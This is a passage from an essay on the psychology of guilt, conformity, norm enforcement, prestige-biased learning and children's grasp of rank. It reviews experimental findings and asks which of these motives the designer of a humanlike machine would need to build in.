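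If guilt only corrected the weight people give to others' welfare, it would still permit some obvious wrongs. Suppose Maria could take money from Ben's wallet, and he would assume he had spent it. The money is worth 100 points to each of them. If she gives his welfare the correct weight, *w* = 0.6, his loss counts for 60 and her gain for 100, so she should take the money and feel fine. Most people would feel guilty, so their guilt must respond to what belongs to Ben, or to what friends owe each other, as well as to how much he loses. A designer would therefore have to add something like respect for property and promises, or make the agent weight other people's welfare above its own.

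The experiments on humans suggest other faults that the designer would need to prevent. An agent might compensate one person by taking from another, as with the concert tickets. If discovering harm triggered its guilt, it might learn to avoid checking for harm, like the people who chose without finding out what would happen to the stranger. It might also feel no guilt about harming anyone whose welfare it gave no weight.

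If an agent had guilt and no other social emotion, the largest gap in its norm-following would be harmless conventions. Guilt would lead it to drive on the correct side of the road, because breaking that convention can kill people. Guilt would also lead it to wear dark clothes to a funeral if it knew that a red dress would hurt the widow. But eating with the wrong fork harms nobody, and it may embarrass only the person holding it. The agent might use the right fork to spare an anxious host, but it would have no reason to do so when dining alone, or to correct a guest who used the wrong one.

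## Why people conform: information, approval and rank

A guest at a formal dinner doesn't know which of two forks to use for the fish. Three people across the table pick up the smaller one, so she does too. She may copy them because she thinks they probably know which is right, which is informational conformity, or because she wants to avoid disapproval, which is normative conformity. A concern for rank could lie behind normative conformity, but someone can conform for information without caring what anybody thinks of them.

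### Wrong answers about lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students in small groups to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one member of each group was a real participant. The rest were Asch's accomplices, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. Asch's Scientific American article *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that the 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of the rounds in which the group did, although people who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

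Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern. The error rate was 33 per cent among unpaid participants and 25 per cent among the roughly half who were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Someone who believes the group is right has no reason to change her answer for a franc. So some of the unpaid participants probably knew the right answer and kept it to themselves, though the money may also have made people look more carefully.

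Other replications have had mixed results. Franzen and Mader cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25 per cent, and a small Japanese study in which women conformed but men did not. Studies of payment have also produced conflicting results. In one, money halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people want to be right, because other people's answers are more useful when the right answer is harder to see.

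Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) is the classic attempt to separate the two kinds of conformity. It defines informational influence as accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence as conforming to someone's positive expectations. New York University students judged lines in one of several conditions. Some sat with three accomplices and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed what three other people had supposedly chosen. Another group did the same but heard that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win Broadway tickets for every member. Each participant faced a unanimous wrong majority 24 times.

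| Condition | Participants | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 15 | 12.47 |

Anonymity reduced errors only a little, perhaps because many participants didn't realise that they were anonymous. The prize more than doubled errors, which is odd because every error hurt the group's chances. Seven of the 15 people in the prize condition wrote, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, whereas nobody in the anonymous condition without a prize mentioned one. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that belonging to a group strengthens normative influence. But the prize also gave the others a reason to look carefully, so participants may have trusted their answers more. Rank explains the result poorly either way, because the winners would all get the same prize and nobody was supposed to know who had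 given which answer.

Expectations could also make people more independent. Some of the anonymous participants wrote down their judgment before they saw the others' answers. Those who signed the sheet and knew they would hand it in averaged 1.38 errors, while those who wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would see averaged 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard also counted people's expectations of themselves as a normative influence, and thought these expectations might come from approval that parents once gave for self-reliance. The pad may also have helped simply by keeping people from misremembering what they had first seen.

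### Conforming in order to be right

Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that a machine can influence people by giving them information. If someone thinks one line is longer than another and a reliable measuring instrument shows otherwise, she will probably change her mind, even though she has no wish to please the instrument.

The arithmetic is the same with people. A birdwatcher photographs a distant bird and thinks it is a buzzard, not a kite. Both are equally common in the area, and she is right about such birds 70 per cent of the time. An app then shows her that three strangers, who are as good at this as she is and haven't seen one another's answers, all think it is a kite. There are two ways this could have happened:

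- The bird is a kite, she is wrong and the other three are right. The probability of those four answers is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1029.
- The bird is a buzzard, she is right and the other three are wrong. The probability of those four answers is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0189.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a kite is 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.0189), or about 84 per cent. She should write "kite" in her notebook even if nobody will ever read it. She only needs to want accurate notes and have some idea of how reliable people are.

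The result depends on her own accuracy and on whether the strangers judged independently. If two of them had copied the third, there would be only one real opinion against hers, and each answer would have a 50 per cent chance of being right. If she were right 95 per cent of the time, she should keep her answer, though with only 60 per cent confidence.

In Asch's task, everyone could see the lines equally well. If a participant thought the others were judging independently, she should have trusted three who agreed over herself, however good everyone's eyesight was. So a person who cared only about the truth might have conformed more than Asch's participants did. But the participants heard the others answer in turn, and may have suspected that they were copying each other or that the task was a trick. A high rate of conformity is therefore evidence of a social motive only if researchers also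 know how reliable the participants thought the others were.

### Approval, safety, belonging and rank

Normative conformity can have several motives. A new member of a book group hates the novel that everyone else loves, but says she loved it too. She may enjoy pleasing them (approval), fear they will mock her (punishment), hope they will keep inviting her (belonging), or want them to look up to her for her taste (rank).

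Making choices anonymous doesn't separate these motives. If the group voted on the novel by secret ballot, her vote couldn't bring her approval or mockery, or affect her place in the group or her standing. Excluding people looks more promising. If someone wants to belong, being left out of one group should make her agree more with the next. But hierometer theory would predict the same of someone who has lost status, since agreeing is a way of backing down. To separate belonging from rank, researchers could give people false forecasts of their status and inclusion, as in the self-esteem experiments, and then measure how much they conform.

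Personality measures provide only weak evidence about why people conform. Franzen and Mader found no clear link between conformity and self-esteem or the need for approval, except for a small link with the need for approval among women. This is some evidence against approval as the main motive, but they acknowledge that their measures may have been too crude. An earlier study of 64 women found that those with a greater need for approval conformed more.

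Some conformity seems to be a precaution. *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior* argues from two studies that the apparent East Asian preference for conformity is a default strategy for avoiding a bad reputation. A person can follow that strategy without wanting higher status. A new member of a book group, for example, may just want to keep the others from thinking she is a snob.

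Another approach is to prompt people to think about a particular goal and see whether they conform more. *Going Along Versus Going Alone* (Griskevicius, Goldstein and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments of this kind. Thinking about protecting themselves made both men and women conform more. Thinking about attracting a partner made women conform more to other people's preferences, but made men conform less. The men were most likely to disagree when doing so made them unique, and when the question was a matter of taste rather than fact. They seem to have wanted to stand out without risking being wrong. Many effects of such prompts have failed to replicate, so these findings need independent confirmation. Even if the effects are real, the men may have been trying to attract a partner rather than outrank anyone.

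### When concern for rank reduces conformity

Rank can give people a reason to break with convention as well as to follow it, so those most concerned about rank need not be the most conventional. The sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman studied stock analysts, who rarely advise investors to sell because they fear losing access to the companies they cover. Stanford University's business school reports that less than 5 per cent of recommendations in 1996 were to sell, and that the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to make them (Stanford GSB, 2001). They found the same pattern among 516 law firms in Silicon Valley, where firms at the top and bottom were the most willing to take up family law, which had less prestige than corporate law.

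Their explanation is that people at the top feel secure, people at the bottom have nothing to gain by conforming, and people in the middle could still move either way. But the studies measured people's position, not how much they wanted to improve it. A leading analyst may care about rank as much as a middling one but be able to take more risks safely. Careers also bring money and clients, so a middling analyst might conform to keep her job. *Squeezed in the Middle* points out that researchers dropped the early work on this pattern before identifying the psychological mechanism behind it.

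The pattern can also reverse. In *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) studied conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969, when being German or Austrian gave a conductor extra status. Moderately successful conductors were the most conventional among the Germans and Austrians, but the least conventional among the rest. Prato and colleagues argue that even very successful conductors without the right background felt insecure and so took fewer risks. Phillips and Zuckerman had warned that their theory applied only in a narrow range of settings.

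Breaking a norm can even raise someone's status. A speaker who wears red trainers to a formal conference may seem too successful to need to dress up. In *The Red Sneakers Effect*, Bellezza, Gino and Keinan (2014) found that observers inferred status and competence from nonconformity, but not if it looked accidental, if they didn't know the setting, or if there was no norm to break. Other researchers need to replicate this result, because concerns about data have led journals to retract several other papers that Francesca Gino co-authored. The Many Co-Authors project examines her joint papers and records which studies she worked on.

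*Breaking the rules to rise to power* (2011) reports four studies in which people who violated norms, for example by taking someone else's coffee, seemed more powerful to observers, apparently because observers inferred that they could do as they liked. This kind of power is closer to dominance than to prestige, because prestige depends on admiration and few people admire someone for taking another person's coffee.

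People also resist majorities for reasons that need not involve rank. In *What motivates nonconformity?* (2009), people with a strong need to feel unique yielded less to the majority. Someone can want to be different without wanting to be better. For example, a teenager might dye her hair green because all her friends have blue hair.

Leaving out a desire for rank might remove some of a humanlike machine's reasons to follow norms, but it would also remove some reasons to flout them, which is mildly encouraging for the machine's designer.

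### What following a norm requires

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an exact account of social norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out. On her account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to do so on condition that they have two kinds of expectation:

- **Empirical expectations:** they believe that enough other people follow the rule in this kind of situation.
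- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps that those people will punish them if they don't.

A social norm in this sense usually requires something that a selfish person would rather avoid. Driving on the left is a convention, which people have a selfish reason to follow once others do. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm, because most people would do it even if nobody else did.

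Two flatmates share a bathroom. Each wants it clean but would prefer the other to clean it. The table shows how one of them ranks the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), before and after a norm of sharing the work takes hold.

| Outcome | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 3 | 4 |
| Only the other flatmate cleans | 4 | 2 |
| Neither cleans | 2 | 3 |
| Only she cleans | 1 | 1 |

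Without a norm of cleaning, a person sharing a flat does better by not cleaning, whatever her flatmate does. The norm turns this conflict into a coordination problem, in which she prefers to clean if she expects her flatmate to clean, and otherwise still prefers not to.

The account doesn't specify why her preferences change. She might fear an argument, feel guilty about leaving her flatmate all the work, or think he is entitled to expect her help. She might also want him to look up to her, but Bicchieri's conditions don't require it. An agent needs beliefs about what others do and demand, and some motive that makes those beliefs matter to her, which may or may not be concern for standing.

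Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested whether people follow a rule when they are alone and anonymous and breaking it hurts nobody. They gave online participants 20 units of money and took away one unit per second while the participants moved a circle across a screen. Participants were told that the rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green, but nothing stopped them from going straight through. Seventy per cent waited, and 58 per cent did among those who first answered questions to check that they understood what waiting would cost them. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

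Gächter and colleagues then asked other participants what they would do if various proportions of people disapproved of breaking the rule. 35 per cent said they would follow it if fewer than a fifth disapproved, rising to 56 per cent if more than four-fifths did. About 19 per cent would follow it however few people disapproved, and 29 per cent would always break it. The disapproval couldn't affect anyone's standing, because nobody would know who had jumped the light. Just knowing that others would disapprove therefore seems to be enough to make some people follow the rule.

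Participants may have wanted to please the researchers, and *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* could not rule this out in similar research. But 60 per cent of students followed the rule in a laboratory at Nottingham, about the same as online, and one might expect more obedience in the laboratory if this were the main reason, because the experimenter there knows who is taking part. Habit is harder to exclude. Bicchieri suggests that people learn norms in small groups, where others can retaliate, and then follow them by default elsewhere, so they could still have learned the norms originally because they cared about their standing.

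### Punishing people who broke a norm

A train passenger wearing headphones can't hear the man playing videos at full volume at the far end of the carriage. She sees other passengers wince, walks over and tells him to turn them off. Psychologists call this third-party punishment, in which an unharmed bystander accepts some loss or risk to punish someone. Her willingness to follow the norm, which explains why she keeps her own phone quiet, doesn't explain why she risks a row with a stranger.

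Everyone in the carriage benefits if somebody speaks up, but each person would rather somebody else did it. A further norm that people should speak up would create the same problem again, because someone would then have to tell off those who stayed quiet.

A desire for reputation could explain why people punish wrongdoers. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* cites research in which punishing wrongdoers brought social rewards and made people seem trustworthy. The rewards can also include rank. In *Both Loved and Feared*, Gordon, Madden and Lea (2014) asked people to judge characters in short stories. Characters who punished on someone else's behalf seemed as dominant as those who were aggressive in other ways, but more likeable. Participants also thought that only a dominant person could intervene successfully. Enforcing norms may therefore both display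 rank and require it, so it supports a rank-based explanation better than following norms does.

Yet people sometimes punish when it cannot improve their reputation. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* describes an experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski in which punishers paid to hide what they had done. They evidently cared what others thought, but if they had punished to impress people, they would have wanted them to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another experiment, in which bystanders who saw an unfair division of money tended to compensate the victim, and punished the offender when they couldn't compensate. They seem to have wanted to put things right more than to look formidable, although generosity can impress people too.

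A bystander might also punish to preserve the norm. In another experiment by Gächter and colleagues, participants saw how others had behaved at the red light. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about eight percentage points. Someone who likes quiet trains therefore has a reason to stop the first loud phone call. But in a city of millions, one telling-off makes almost no difference to the norm, so she probably needs a more immediate motive, such as anger on the other passengers' behalf.

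For a stricter test, researchers could let bystanders pay to secretly take money from someone who had cheated a stranger, and make the loss look like bad luck. Neither the cheat nor the victim would know about the punishment, so the bystander couldn't be admired or feared for it. If people still paid, their reason would have to be something other than reputation. A designer might not need to know that reason, because she could build a machine that follows norms but leaves punishment to people.

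## Learning from prestigious people without seeking prestige

The guest who doesn't know which fork to use could ignore the majority and copy one person, such as the elderly woman everyone else at the table keeps glancing at. Psychologists call this prestige-biased learning, a preference for copying people whom others respect. The learner has to notice who has status but can do so without wanting it, just as a vegetarian can tell from the queues which butcher is the best without wanting meat.

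### An evolutionary theory of prestige

The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White argued in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that prestige arose because people learn from one another. A young man who wants to hunt well will do better copying the best hunter in the camp than copying someone at random. But it is hard to tell who the best hunter is, because even good hunters can go a long time without a large kill. It is also hard to tell which of a hunter's habits matter. His success might depend on how he makes his bow, how he tracks animals or how well he sleeps. The young man therefore needs to spend a lot of time with the hunter, who can refuse.

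To gain access, learners offer deference, such as praise, unasked-for help, or excusing the hunter from some of his duties. The best hunters end up with the most followers, so a newcomer can look at whom others follow instead of judging skill himself. Deference also makes prestige worth having, which gives experts a reason to attract learners. Henrich and Gil-White think this is why prestigious people are often modest, whereas dominant people swagger. But deference may not always benefit the learner. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, point out that when many people defer to the same expert, each has little chance of learning from him.

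*Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi, 2012) divides learning from prestigious people into four tendencies, only one of which involves wanting prestige.

| Tendency | Who needs it | What that person has to want |
|---|---|---|
| Paying attention to who has prestige | Learner | Skill |
| Deferring to people who have it | Learner | The expert's company or instruction |
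| Producing something others can copy | Expert | Anything that leads to skilled work in view of others |
| Valuing prestige | Expert | Prestige |

Atkisson and colleagues consider all four necessary for the whole system, but no single person needs all of them. The young hunter has to realise that deference pleases the expert, but he doesn't have to want any himself, just as someone who dislikes chocolate can give it as a present.

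*Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a rival theory from the writer Kevin Simler, in which prestige is a kind of credit for the good someone has done for others, and admiration has little to do with learning. Simler calls admiring people and seeking prestige "complementary teaming instincts" that help individuals stay in a group. Even if he is right, these are two instincts, and a person could in principle have one without the other.

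### Preschoolers and the woman others watched

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, tested whether young children learn from people who attract attention. In the first of two experiments, 23 children averaging about four years old watched a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched one of the women for ten seconds and ignored the other. In later clips, the women appeared separately and made different choices; for example, one happily drank blue water and grimaced at yellow, while the other did the reverse. The children then made their own choices. The odds that they would copy a woman were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her, although the effect didn't extend to the names the women gave to new objects.

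In the second experiment, 48 children saw bystanders watch one woman either while she used objects or while she ate and drank. The children copied her 69 per cent of the time when their own choice was of the same kind, and 52 per cent of the time, about chance, when it was of the other kind. If the bystanders had simply made her more noticeable, the children should have copied her in both cases.

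But the children didn't seem to admire her, since they were no more likely to pick her as a playmate. When the experimenter asked whom the bystanders had been looking at, only 22 children named one of the women, and only 12 of those were right, about as many as guessing would produce. The children probably weren't copying her to share her prestige, since they showed no sign of knowing she had any. They might still have wanted to please the experimenter, but that is a wish for approval rather than rank.

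The effect may be limited. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a later study by Chudek in which children aged two to seven watched women trying to get stickers out of a puzzle box. The children copied unnecessary steps as often from a woman others had ignored as from one others had watched.

### When learners can see who succeeds

If people copy prestigious people in order to gain skill, they should rely on prestige less when they can see directly who is skilled. If they simply like imitating prestigious people, seeing who is skilled should make little difference.

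In the first experiment with adults, Atkisson and colleagues paid students according to how well the virtual arrowheads they designed performed over 90 hunts. The students could copy arrowheads that other players had supposedly made, and could see how long four people had spent looking at each one. These viewing times were random, but each extra second raised the odds of copying an arrowhead by 2 to 5 per cent, though the effect was statistically clear for only two of the four arrowheads tested. In the last 30 hunts the students could also see hunting scores, yet viewing times predicted their choices about as well as the scores did. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the earlier hunts had trained them to rely on viewing times.

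Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, avoided this problem by giving different groups different information from the start. The 269 participants played a live quiz in groups of up to ten, and could copy another player's answer instead of giving their own. After 40 questions, they could find out how often others had copied each player. Players preferred these copy counts to meaningless ID numbers if the early copiers had been able to see scores, but they preferred the scores when they could look at those themselves.

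In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more exactly. They put 800 people into groups of ten and asked them to judge whether there were more blue or yellow dots. On 40 rounds, each participant also chose someone to copy, after seeing how often the group had copied each member and how accurate each had been on recent rounds. The researchers varied how many rounds the accuracy figure covered.

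| Rounds covered by the accuracy figure | Weight of prestige relative to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

People went mostly by accuracy when it was a good guide and mostly by prestige when accuracy was little more than luck, as one would expect if they wanted the right answer. Participants in both this experiment and the quiz could earn more by copying well, but earned nothing when others copied them.

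Morgan and colleagues also simulated the evolution of prestige-biased learning. Each individual had three genes, which set its sensitivity to prestige, its sensitivity to accuracy, and the weight it gave to each. Its reproductive success depended on the ability of those it copied. Over 5,000 generations, the population evolved a sensitivity to prestige close to that of the human participants. No gene made individuals want prestige, and having prestige brought them no benefit, so attention to other people's prestige can evolve without a status drive. But in the simulation, anyone could copy skilled individuals without giving them anything in return, whereas real experts may need persuading.

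### Doubts about prestige bias

Jiménez and Mesoudi judged the evidence mixed overall. Prestige is useful to a learner only if prestigious people are skilled. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters did better on tests of archery, bow strength and knowledge of animal calls. But a study of the Tsimane in Bolivia found no clear link between men's prestige and their knowledge of medicinal plants. Most of the men villagers named as important held formal positions, so the study may have measured power as well as respect. Anthropologists' records contain surprisingly few descriptions of people copying the prestigious, though earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for them.

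Prestige can also grow out of luck. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, compare its growth to drawing balls from an urn. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, so a colour drawn early by chance becomes more likely to be drawn again. In their model, if learners went by prestige alone, skilled people would attract no more followers on average than unskilled ones. Prestige can indicate skill only if someone judges skill directly.

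In *Rethinking prestige bias*, the philosopher Azita Chellappoo (2020) doubts that people have a special bias towards copying prestigious people. She objects that experiments often define prestige as attention from others, a definition that comes from the theory they are meant to test and isn't what most people mean by the word. Prestige in the ordinary sense doesn't always lead to copying. Stephen Hawking had enormous prestige, but few of his admirers tried to do physics. When people do copy experts, ordinary reasoning may explain it. Chellappoo imagines a pregnant woman who asks her mother and her doctor what to eat, then gives up brie because she wants a healthy baby and has good reason to think they know more than she does.

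Chellappoo's criticism makes it less likely that evolution built a mechanism specifically for copying prestigious people, especially since people use prestige so flexibly. But it doesn't imply that the learner wants status. The woman in Cambridge isn't avoiding brie to be admired. If Chellappoo is right, the designer of a humanlike machine may not even need to build in an interest in other people's prestige. A machine that wanted to be right could work out that the people others pay attention to are often worth learning from.

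### Copying people in order to be admired

Many people copy those they admire because they want to be admired too. A medical student may imitate a famous surgeon in the hope of becoming one. Chellappoo notes that fans copy celebrities' clothes or make-up without trying to learn what made them successful. Some of these fans presumably hope to impress their friends, though others may simply like the clothes. If all prestige-biased learning were driven by the wish to be admired, someone without a desire for status would have no reason to do it.

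A case in which copying can't impress anyone helps to separate the desire to learn from the desire for prestige. Tom, who cleans a hospital ward, notices that the junior doctors watch one consultant, Dr Shah, more closely than any other, and that she scrubs each thumb separately when she washes her hands. He doesn't know whether her patients catch fewer infections. He lives alone, and he starts scrubbing his thumbs the same way before he makes dinner, without ever mentioning it to anyone.

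Tom can copy Dr Shah's handwashing without wanting status. He wants to avoid food poisoning, and the junior doctors' attention to Dr Shah suggests that she knows what she is doing. But washing his hands in private doesn't prove that he does it to avoid food poisoning. He may be practising for when others will see him, or he may enjoy feeling a little like Dr Shah.

His response to new information could show which motive he has. Suppose he learns that the junior doctors watch Dr Shah only because she decides who gets promoted. If he copied her for the sake of his health, he now has less reason to, because their attention is no longer evidence of her skill. If he copied her to become important, he has at least as much reason as before. Or suppose a trial shows that scrubbing the thumbs separately makes no difference. If he only wanted to stay healthy, he should stop doing it, but if he liked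 feeling close to her, he might carry on.

People in the quiz and the dot experiment behaved more like someone who wants to stay healthy, because they paid less attention to prestige when they had better evidence of skill. They may have learned as children to copy respected people because it won them praise, but praise need not have been their motive during the experiment.

### A population in which nobody wants prestige

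If everyone could tell whom others respected but nobody wanted respect, learners could still find experts easily, but the experts would have less reason to put up with them.

Much teaching would probably continue if nobody sought prestige, because relatives do a lot of it and care whether the learner does well. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe research in Fiji, where pregnant and breastfeeding women learn food taboos mainly from older female relatives, though almost a quarter also reported learning from women known locally for their wisdom. Honey collectors in southern India learn mostly from fathers, brothers and older kin, and turn more to successful collectors as they get older. If experts stopped teaching, people would still learn the basics at home, but they might miss the improvements that only the best practitioners know.

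Learners could also offer experts something other than admiration. In a study of student research teams that Jiménez and Mesoudi cite, students who thought they had little expertise gave more help to teammates they saw as experts, and teams did better when help went both ways. An expert who doesn't care about prestige may still want help carrying her equipment. She may also be fond of her pupils, want the work to continue after she dies, or enjoy their delight when they understand something.

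More skill might go unnoticed if nobody wanted to show it off. The three best players in Brand's quiz all happened to be in groups that couldn't see scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times. But with no prestige to gain, fewer people would pretend to be more competent than they are. People tend to give higher rank to those who seem confident, which rewards that kind of pretence.

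If people didn't seek prestige, some kinds of innovation would suffer more than others. A potter would still have a reason to find a way to stop her pots from cracking, because she would benefit from it herself, and her neighbours could copy it. Curiosity would also lead people to try things. The innovations most at risk would be those that take years of work and mainly help strangers. Pay or concern for others could sometimes replace ambition, but someone would have to provide the pay, and concern for strangers is often weak.

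Groups might also find it harder to organise themselves. Cheng suggests in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that prestigious people may encourage cooperation, as well as share knowledge, in return for deference. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) models how prestige can make groups more cooperative. If a respected villager starts repairing a bridge, people who tend to copy her may join in. They would do so whatever her reason, but fewer people might volunteer to go first without a desire for respect.

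Influence wouldn't be equal in this population, either. In the model that Morgan and colleagues used, if distance doesn't matter, someone with prestige *P* attracts learners in proportion to (1 + *P*)^*s*, where *s* is the learners' sensitivity to prestige. They estimated *s* at 2.76 in their human participants. A person with a prestige of 9 would therefore be almost seven times (2^2.76) as likely to attract the next learner as a person with a prestige of 4. A few people could end up with most of the influence even if none of them had sought it. An expert whom everyone consulted might start to hide what she knew if she got nothing from their respect.

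## The order in which children acquire norms, shame and rank

Preschoolers will copy a woman whom bystanders have watched, but the children don't seem to want her prestige. Children of the same age already tell others off for playing a game wrongly. If people follow and enforce norms because they want rank, the desire for rank should appear no later than norm-following.

To test this, researchers have to separate recognising rank from caring about one's own rank. Suppose three-year-old Leo notices that the other children at his nursery always let Sam go first on the slide. He has recognised Sam's rank, but he may not mind going after Sam. If he tells a younger girl that she mustn't climb up the slide, he is enforcing a norm, and he could do that without having noticed Sam's rank.

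| Rough age | What children start to do | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 months | Expect the bigger or better-supported agent to win | Recognising rank |
| 12–15 months | Expect whoever won before to win again | Recognising rank |
| 18–24 months | Act differently when someone is watching | Others' reactions |
| About 2 | Reach for a puppet that others give way to | Preferring people of high rank |
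| 2–3 years | Object when a puppet plays a game wrongly | Enforcing norms |
| About 3 | Show pride and shame, and mind losing a race | Judging themselves |
| 5 years | Behave better when another child is watching | Reputation |
| 4–7 years | Judge their own ability by how well others do | Their own rank |

These are the ages at which children have passed particular tests, so an easier test could lower any of them.

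### Babies who expect someone to give way

Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so researchers can study their expectations before they can talk. Thomsen and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, showed infants an animation of a large block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a platform separately, in opposite directions, then set off at the same time and bumped into each other in the middle. In one ending the small block bowed down and moved aside, and in the other the large block did.

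In the first experiment, 16 infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for 20 seconds on average when the large block gave way, and for 12 seconds when the small one did. The second experiment tested 16 infants in each of four age groups. The table gives their average looking times in seconds.

| Age | Large block gives way | Small block gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 9 months | 11.9 | 6.7 |
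| 10 months | 21.7 | 14.4 |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 | 18.0 |

Thomsen and colleagues conclude that the expectation develops between eight and ten months. The result for ten-month-olds was barely significant, even on a lenient one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The evidence is much firmer at 12 months. In three further experiments, the blocks did not compete. The large block bowed by itself, or behind the other's back, or the blocks had no faces and slid past each other. Infants in these experiments looked about equally long whichever block was involved, so they were not just interested in seeing a big object fall over.

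Expecting a big block to beat a small one may require only an idea about size. Rank should also carry over from one contest to the next, so Mascaro and Csibra (2012), in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*, tested whether infants expect this of agents of the same size. At 12 months but not at nine, infants who had seen one agent repeatedly take objects from another expected it to win again when a new kind of object appeared. At 15 months but not at 12, they expected an agent that had pushed another out of a small enclosure to win a contest over objects too. Infants who saw A beat B and B beat C had no detectable expectation about whether A or C would win, so they seemed to think of dominance as a relation between two individuals rather than a quality of each one.

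In both of those studies, one agent won by strength or speed. Bas and Sebastian-Galles (2021), in *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance*, showed infants films of two women who both wanted a teddy bear. The women looked at each other, then one took the bear while the other stepped back and bent her head. Later both wanted the same armchair. Eighteen-month-olds watched for 98 per cent of the final scene if the woman who had lost the bear got the chair, compared with 84 per cent if the earlier winner got it. Fifteen-month-olds watched both endings equally. When the infants saw photographs of the two women side by side, they showed no preference for either. The older infants had apparently noticed who usually got her way without being more drawn to her.

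Infants can soon tell why people obey someone, as well as whom they obey. Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian (2018) found that 21-month-olds expected characters to keep following a leader's order after the leader left, but to follow a bully's order only while the bully was present. The infants were making something close to the distinction between prestige and dominance, several months before most children can explain it.

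### Toddlers who choose the winner

Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force*, showed children aged 21 to 31 months two puppets whose paths crossed. When one puppet gave way, 20 of 23 toddlers reached for the puppet that got through. When a puppet got through by knocking the other down, 18 of 22 reached for the one that had fallen.

Younger infants do the reverse. In Thomas and Sarnecka's experiments, reported in *Infants Choose Those Who Defer in Conflicts*, infants aged 10 to 16 months chose the puppet that gave way, but had no preference when both puppets could get what they wanted. Thomas and Sarnecka suggest that humans, like many other species, start out avoiding high-ranking individuals, then begin to approach them because they can be useful.

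A toddler who likes the puppet that gets through may just want a capable friend, so none of this shows that toddlers want to be the winner themselves. If anything, the preference is about whom to be near, which has more to do with belonging than with rank.

### Which findings have held up

These are small studies in a field where some famous results have failed to replicate. ManyBabies, a consortium of over 800 researchers, repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that infants' preference for the sing-song speech adults use with babies was replicated across 67 laboratories. Three later projects found no effect or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

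In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed him down. Lucca and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate this result in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567, of whom about 49 per cent chose the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Replication results are little better for a related experiment, in which a character helps or hinders someone opening a box. FORRT's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others* records a 2026 replication in which 58 per cent of 24 Norwegian infants and 57 per cent of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper, which could easily be chance.

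Thomas and colleagues also measured which of two puppets children reached for, so their result needs the same kind of large test. It may replicate better, because their toddlers were much older than the infants in the failed replication and all but a few chose the same puppet. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation* argues that the wider evidence, including research on dominance, still supports the possibility that infants evaluate how others behave.

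None of the first four ManyBabies projects tested dominance, so the looking-time findings haven't been checked in a large multi-laboratory study either. But different laboratories, using both cartoons and real people, have found that infants expect an earlier winner to win again. The general claim that children recognise some kind of rank by about 18 months is therefore safer than any of the exact ages reported.

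### Telling a puppet how to play

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught made-up games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In one game, called daxing, the player used a bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet, Max, announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, Max did the same thing, but the experimenter had presented both actions as acceptable.

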